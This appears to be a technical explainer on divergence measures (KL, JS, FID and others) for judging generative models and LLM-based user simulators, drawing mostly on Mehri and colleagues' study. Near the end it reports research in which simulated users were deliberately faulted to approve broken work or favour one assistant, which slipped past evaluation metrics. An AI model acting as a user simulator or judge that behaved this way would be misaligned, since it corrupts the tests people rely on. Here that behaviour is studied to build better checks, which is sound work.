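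Most of those metrics use Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fits one bell curve to the network's internal features for real images and another to those for generated images, then measures the distance between the two curves. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the features without assuming a bell curve, and FID∞ corrects FID for sample size. The Inception Score is higher when the network assigns a high probability to one class for each image and the images cover many classes. Its formula doesn't include the real images.

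Betzalel and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs:

| Metric | Agreement with forward KL | Agreement with backward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Backward KL | 0.89 | 1 |
| FID∞ | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| KID | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| FID | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Forward and backward KL ranked about 94% of pairs of models in the same order. FID agreed with forward KL on about 85% of pairs, and the Inception Score agreed with backward KL on about 76%. Late in training, FID and the Inception Score fluctuated while both KLs barely changed, so a small improvement in either score may not mean the model got better. Betzalel and colleagues recommend dropping the Inception Score and replacing FID with FID∞.

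The 0.89 does not show that the direction of KL rarely matters, because the models differed mainly in size and training time. A larger or better-trained model probably misses fewer modes and also produces fewer spurious ones. None of the models came from adversarial training, which tends to drop modes, and none had its unlikely outputs removed. There is no reason to expect such agreement when models differ in the kind of fault they have, as A and B do.

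A measure that agrees with KL may still not match human judgement. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* reports a large experiment in which people judged the realism of generated images, and no existing metric correlated strongly with their judgements.

### Direction, entropy or reference?

When two measures use the same reference and both include the entropy but still rank two models differently, the cause is the direction of KL. Franca and Tong's compression scores for two diffusion models, Plaid and ELF-M, are an example. Plaid has the lower forward score (0.085 bits per byte, against 0.181 for ELF-M), so it covers real text better. ELF-M has the lower backward score (0.050, against 0.075 for Plaid), so less of what it writes is unlike real text. Human raters who saw only 35-word openings also put ELF-M slightly ahead, though each model had fewer than 50 comparisons.

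Backward cross-entropy omits the entropy term in backward KL, which explains why stricter decoding rules seemed to improve results, why small temperature changes reordered the diffusion models, and why Periodic beat nearly all of them. The same fault affects any score that averages ratings of individual texts, including human ratings. The average can never exceed the rating of the best single text, so a model that writes only that text gets the highest possible score. Nemotron's ratings tended to rise as the models' variety fell.

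The choice of reference explains why total variation moved in opposite directions for the same decoding rules, and why either direction of KL could look like the better guide to quality. How researchers represent the texts can matter as much as the reference. When Franca and Tong kept the network that turns texts into numbers fixed, MAUVE and three other distance measures ranked the 16 generators in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. Changing the network moved ELF-M from second place to ninth.

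## What do the three measures show about simulated users?

A shop that tests its assistant on simulated customers needs them to behave like real customers, in the right proportions. In May 2026, Mehri and colleagues published a study that scored 24 simulators by forward KL, backward KL and JS divergence on two kinds of task. They found a large gap between simulated and real users. But one step in the calculation seems to have removed most of the difference between the two KL scores, so the results are weaker evidence about missed and spurious modes than they appear.

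### From conversations to scores

The real data came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT on a public website. Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 conversations in which the user wanted code and 5,000 in which the user wanted a piece of writing. For each one, the simulator received a summary of the user's goal and had a new conversation with a fixed assistant, Qwen3.5-122B. Its instructions included reminders that users make typos, find typing a chore and reveal information gradually.

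Qwen3.5-122B then described the user's behaviour in every conversation, real and simulated, along six facets. Four describe how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, gives background information and writes over the whole conversation. The other two label the function of each message, such as asking, confirming or thanking, under two established schemes, DAMSL and SGD. The descriptions had to leave out the topic. K-means sorted the embedded descriptions into 500 clusters. P is the distribution of real conversations over these clusters, and Q is the distribution of simulated ones.

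Seven of the simulators were closed commercial models and 15 were open ones. The other two, UserLM-8b and humanlm-opinion, are small models that researchers had trained specifically to imitate users. These are the scores of six simulators, below the real-versus-real baseline:

| Source | Coding, forward | Coding, backward | Coding, JS | Writing, forward | Writing, backward | Writing, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
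| Real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.247 | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.482 | 0.489 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.355 | 0.328 | 0.334 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.533 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.660 |

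JS divergence in nats is at most ln 2 times the total variation distance. A JS of 0.246 therefore means that at least 35% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's coding conversations would have to move to another cluster to match real users' cluster shares. For Qwen3.5-2B on writing, at least 95% would have to move. All 24 simulators were further from real users on writing than on coding.

Sampling error alone is about 0.006 for a JS score near 0.25, so the three best simulators on coding are tied. Scores improved steadily with model size in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion one on both tasks. In a side experiment on writing, a Qwen model scored 0.557 before assistant training and 0.609 afterwards. That fits the loss of variety that reinforcement learning can cause, though the experiment covered only one pair of models on one task.

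The simulators resemble each other more than they resemble people. Mehri and colleagues also measured the JS divergence between each pair of simulators. It was below 0.10 for 30% of the pairs, while no simulator came closer than 0.246 to real users. If a shop gets the same test result from three simulators, the reason may be that the simulators share the same faults.

### Why are the forward and backward scores so close?

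On coding, the two KL scores differ by less than 0.04 for every simulator except UserLM-8b. The JS scores make it hard to believe that nearly every simulator invents about as much behaviour as it misses, even though the small KL differences suggest this.

If JS and the two KLs describe the same pair of distributions, JS can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the KLs. For GPT-5.4 on coding, that limit is 0.13, but the reported JS is 0.248. Every simulator exceeds its limit on both tasks, and so does the real-versus-real baseline. A difference in units doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.4's JS would still be 0.17 nats if the scores were in bits. The scores can't be JS distances either, because the coding baseline of 0.028 would then be a divergence of 0.0008, about thirty times lower than chance alone produces.

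Smoothing explains why the KLs and the JS are nearly equal in the table. The low baseline KL suggests that Mehri and colleagues added 1/k to each cluster's probability, which cuts the KL between similar distributions to about a quarter. The JS is unsmoothed, but for similar distributions it is also about a quarter of the unsmoothed KL.

The match also holds for larger gaps. Suppose the 500 clusters are equally big, and real users supply 85% of the conversations in half of them and 15% in the other half:

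| Measure | No smoothing | 1/k added to probabilities | Reported for GPT-5.4, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.21 | 0.26 | 0.261 |
| Backward KL | 1.21 | 0.26 | 0.265 |
| JS | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.248 |

The reported KL values appear to be smoothed and the JS values unsmoothed. The paper doesn't describe this step, so this is an inference, but it accounts for the broken limit, the nearly equal KLs and the low baseline.

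If the inference is right, the KL columns understate the gap. Under the stricter form of the limit, JS is at most an eighth of the sum of the two KLs, so GPT-5.4's unsmoothed KLs on coding must add up to at least 1.98. The reported ones add up to 0.526. Smoothing also puts a rough ceiling on the scores. A simulator that never entered any cluster containing real users would have infinite KLs without smoothing, but smoothing would reduce both to 0.55 if the clusters were equally big. Most of the KL scores for writing are near or above that level, so those simulators miss nearly everything, and the scores barely distinguish a bad simulator from a worse one.

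After this much smoothing, similar forward and backward KL scores can't show that a simulator has equally low recall and precision. The JS scores don't have this problem, and they support the paper's main conclusions about the size of the gap and how the simulators rank.

### When the direction still changes the verdict

UserLM-8b's coding scores have the widest difference in the main table between forward KL (0.328) and backward KL (0.388). Among the 24 simulators, it ranks fifth by forward KL, joint eleventh by backward KL and seventh by JS. Gemini 3 Flash is worse than UserLM-8b by forward KL but better by the other two measures, so the choice between them depends on whether missed or spurious modes matter more. Smoothing brings forward and backward KL closer together, so UserLM-8b's unsmoothed difference is probably larger.

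On writing, UserLM-8b was the best of the 24 by all three measures. But it was trained on WildChat, and Mehri and colleagues warn that the training data overlap with the test data.

Mehri and colleagues paired simulators by picking one of the two at random for each conversation. Apart from sampling error and changes in the clusters, a mixture's divergence can't exceed the average of its members' divergences, so the useful comparison is with the better member. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored a JS divergence of 0.226 on coding, better than Gemini's 0.246 alone. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave similarly, scored 0.346 together, worse than Gemma's 0.297 alone.

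Adding UserLM-8b to Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a split result on coding:

| Simulator | Forward KL | Backward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with UserLM-8b | 0.244 | 0.269 | 0.251 |

The pair covers real behaviour better but also produces more unrealistic behaviour. The two options' JS scores are within sampling error of each other. The differences are small, but pairing UserLM-8b with GPT-5.4 moved all three scores in the same directions. A shop that wants to expose its assistant to as much real behaviour as possible would choose the pair, and could then discard some of the unrealistic conversations.

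### How far can we trust the clusters?

In one test of the method, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 graduate students 25 sets of three behaviour descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and asked which was the odd one out. The students were right 86.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. This shows that the clusters group similar descriptions, but not that the descriptions are accurate, because the students didn't see the conversations.

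Replacing k-means with either of two other clustering methods barely changed the ranking of simulators, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. Changing the embedding model had a larger effect, especially on backward KL, for which one correlation was as low as 0.80. JS was the most stable measure, or tied for most stable, in every comparison.

The baseline is also reassuring, since its JS is close to the 0.025 expected from chance on both tasks. On the writing task, it is about three standard deviations below 0.025, probably because matching conversations by goal made the two groups of real users more alike than independent samples would be.

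But the baseline doesn't account for the fact that the real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People respond to what an assistant does, so even a perfect simulator could score above the baseline. The goal summaries may also have dropped context that shaped the original user's behaviour. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. We can't tell how much of the 0.246 comes from these problems, and measuring it would take real users talking to the newer assistant.

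### Which behaviours do simulators miss and invent?

Mehri and colleagues repeated the whole analysis for each facet. These are some of the JS scores on coding:

| Facet | Real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Background information | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| Responses to the assistant | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.408 |
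| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.356 |
| DAMSL message labels | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
| SGD message labels | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best overall score but is poor at imitating how people write. UserLM-8b is the best of the 24 at imitating how people write, but it is worse than the leading general models at imitating what people ask for. An overall score of 0.246 would mislead a shop whose assistant has trouble with curt messages.

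On the SGD labels, forward KL is well above backward KL for all 24 simulators on coding. GPT-5.4, for example, scores 0.948 forward and 0.615 backward. Mehri and colleagues conclude that simulators miss the diversity of real users' dialogue, but the baseline, which compares two groups of real users, gives two reasons to doubt this. Its forward KL is also higher than its backward KL, at 0.630 and 0.414, so much of the asymmetry appears even between real people. Its JS of 0.321 is also far more than chance could produce with 500 clusters, so the two groups of real users differ on this facet, for reasons the paper doesn't explain.

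Heavy smoothing may also have reversed the meaning of the asymmetry. Suppose real users spread evenly over 50 of the 500 clusters, and a simulator spreads evenly over the other 450. With 1/k added to the probabilities, forward KL is 0.98 and backward KL is 0.59, close to GPT-5.4's scores. If the simulator used the 50 clusters and real users the other 450, the two scores would swap. So on this facet a high forward KL may mean that real users are less varied than simulated ones and that simulators miss a few very common patterns. The writing data give better evidence of an asymmetry, since the baseline there is balanced (0.490 against 0.501) and forward KL is still higher than backward KL for 23 of the 24 simulators.

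For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, Mehri and colleagues listed the words distinctive of the descriptions in well-captured, missed and hallucinated clusters. The simulator was good at solving problems step by step, which included rejecting proposed solutions, asking for alternatives and pointing out errors. It missed users who write terse messages, issue commands and treat the assistant as a tool. Instead, it produced enthusiasm, greetings, farewells and thanks, even though it had been told that typing is a chore.

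Some of the phrases for missed clusters, such as "did respond" and "evaluation occurred", probably lost a "not" or "no" when the analysis removed common words. If so, they describe people who sent a prompt, took the answer and never replied, which a simulator with a goal to fulfil is unlikely to do.

The three totals don't show any of this. The shop can learn from the word lists, but not from a forward KL of 0.260, that it should add curt customers. However, the lists cover only one simulator and one task, and they depend on Qwen's descriptions.

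### Later studies with the same method

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) aims to make simulators copy particular people. A small model, UserRepGen-4B, reads a conversation and writes descriptions of the user's task and habits, which the simulator then follows. To produce training targets for the model, the researchers ran a simulation from a draft description, had a judge model compare the result with the original conversation, and used the feedback to improve the description. A separate judge scored the trained model's simulations 4.95 out of 10 for faithfulness, against 3.41 for simulations using the untrained model's descriptions and 3.90 for those using GPT-5.5's.

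To check whether the simulated population was also realistic, they clustered 700 original and 700 simulated conversations as before, but reported only JS. They dropped both KLs and added Self-BLEU, the measure of overlap in wording. Lower counts as better for both:

| Source of the descriptions | JS | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, task only | 0.389 | 0.257 |
| Untrained model, task and habits | 0.315 | 0.227 |
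| Reinforcement learning, task and habits | 0.338 | 0.217 |
| UserRepGen-4B, task and habits | 0.273 | 0.192 |

Describing the user's habits helped, and training helped further. But we can't tell whether UserRepGen-4B's simulators started to produce behaviour they had missed or stopped producing behaviour they had invented. Self-BLEU can't tell us either, because it doesn't compare the simulated conversations with the original ones. A simulator could lower it by writing varied nonsense. The paper also gives no Self-BLEU for the original conversations, so we can't know when the simulated ones are varied enough. In the reinforcement-learning row, wording became more varied while the mix of behaviour moved further from the original.

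With so little data, the KLs would have needed heavy smoothing anyway, and even JS is unreliable here. The noise formula gives 0.18 for 700 conversations per side in 500 clusters, and the true noise may be higher because most clusters hold only two or three conversations. Much of the 0.273 could therefore be noise, and the paper reports no real-versus-real baseline. Using 50 clusters would have cut the expected noise to about 0.02. Also, 200 of the 700 "original" conversations came from simulated users, so the target distribution was itself partly simulated.

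Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, kept both KLs and added a more useful measure, coverage, which is the percentage of clusters containing real users that also contain at least one simulated user. They had a language model compare 600 other coding conversations and list how the users differed. They then drew combinations of these traits in roughly the proportions found in the data and told the simulator to adopt them. On the same 5,000 coding conversations, this method cut GPT-5.5's JS from 0.517 to 0.309 and raised its coverage from 63% to 78%. Giving GPT-5.5 ready-made personas instead raised its JS to 0.537 and cut its coverage to 59%.

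Coverage is easier to interpret than a smoothed forward KL, but a single simulated user counts as covering a cluster of a hundred real users. Coverage is therefore best used to count modes that are missing altogether. The KLs and JS in this study also violate the quarter-sum limit, so the study probably used the same smoothing.

Scores from the two studies aren't comparable, even though both studies use the same method and real data. GPT-5.5's score of 0.517 is twice GPT-5.4's in the earlier study, and it seems unlikely that the newer model is that much worse. Triaridis and colleagues used a different assistant, which may have changed how the simulated users behaved.

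### What simulator errors do to a test

Mehri and colleagues didn't measure how the gap affects the testing of assistants, but an example shows how it could. Suppose 40% of the shop's customers write curt messages, and the assistant solves 60% of their problems and 90% of everyone else's. Its true success rate is 78%. If only 5% of simulated customers are curt, its success rate in the test is 88.5%. The error of 10.5 points is the difference in the share of curt customers (35 points) times the difference in success rates (30 points).

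More generally, if success depends only on a customer's cluster, the error is at most the total variation distance times the gap between the best and worst clusters' success rates. This guarantee is weak for the shop, because a JS of 0.246 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.67. With success rates between 60% and 90%, the test could be off by 20 points. It could also be exactly right, if the assistant handles all types of customer equally well. The divergence only helps bound the error, so the shop has to measure success separately for each type to find the actual error.

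*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks of τ-Bench, which tests how well an assistant handles customers' requests. The assistant's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the assistant's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so the errors could cancel out in an average over all the tasks. Simulated customers were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

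Unrealistic behaviour doesn't always invalidate a comparison between assistants. *AutoSim* (2026) studied simulated users of conversational search. The default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the same passages as a real user's. Yet when the model judged which passages were relevant, it ranked search systems much as human assessors did, with a Kendall's tau of up to 0.91. Its behaviour still introduced an evaluation bias, which changing the prompt didn't remove and which disappeared only after the researchers changed the simulator's weights to make it write more like real users.

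Matching the population also doesn't guarantee that each simulated user makes sense. If a simulator made a patient customer impatient and an impatient one patient, the shares would stay the same and all three divergences would still be zero. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing evaluation methods gave simulators lower scores when they were deliberately made worse. They introduced ten faults, one at a time, such as making simulated users pursue the wrong goal, approve broken work, favour one assistant or stop too early. Four earlier methods caught at most six of the ten faults, and none detected the simulator that favoured one assistant, although the favouritism changed the assistants' rankings. Some combined scores rose when simulated users accepted broken work.

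The four methods did not include a cluster divergence, but one that pooled the conversations with all the assistants would also have trouble detecting favouritism, because the extra praise for one assistant could be hidden among the normal conversations with the others. Computing the divergence separately for each assistant would make the favouritism easier to see.

Zhou and colleagues proposed checking whether the simulator ranks assistants as real users do, whether the simulated users as a group behave realistically, and whether each one keeps to the goals, constraints and manner of the person it represents. Together these checks detected all ten faults. When they applied the checks to six simulators, none was best on all three, and the simulator that ranked assistants most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.
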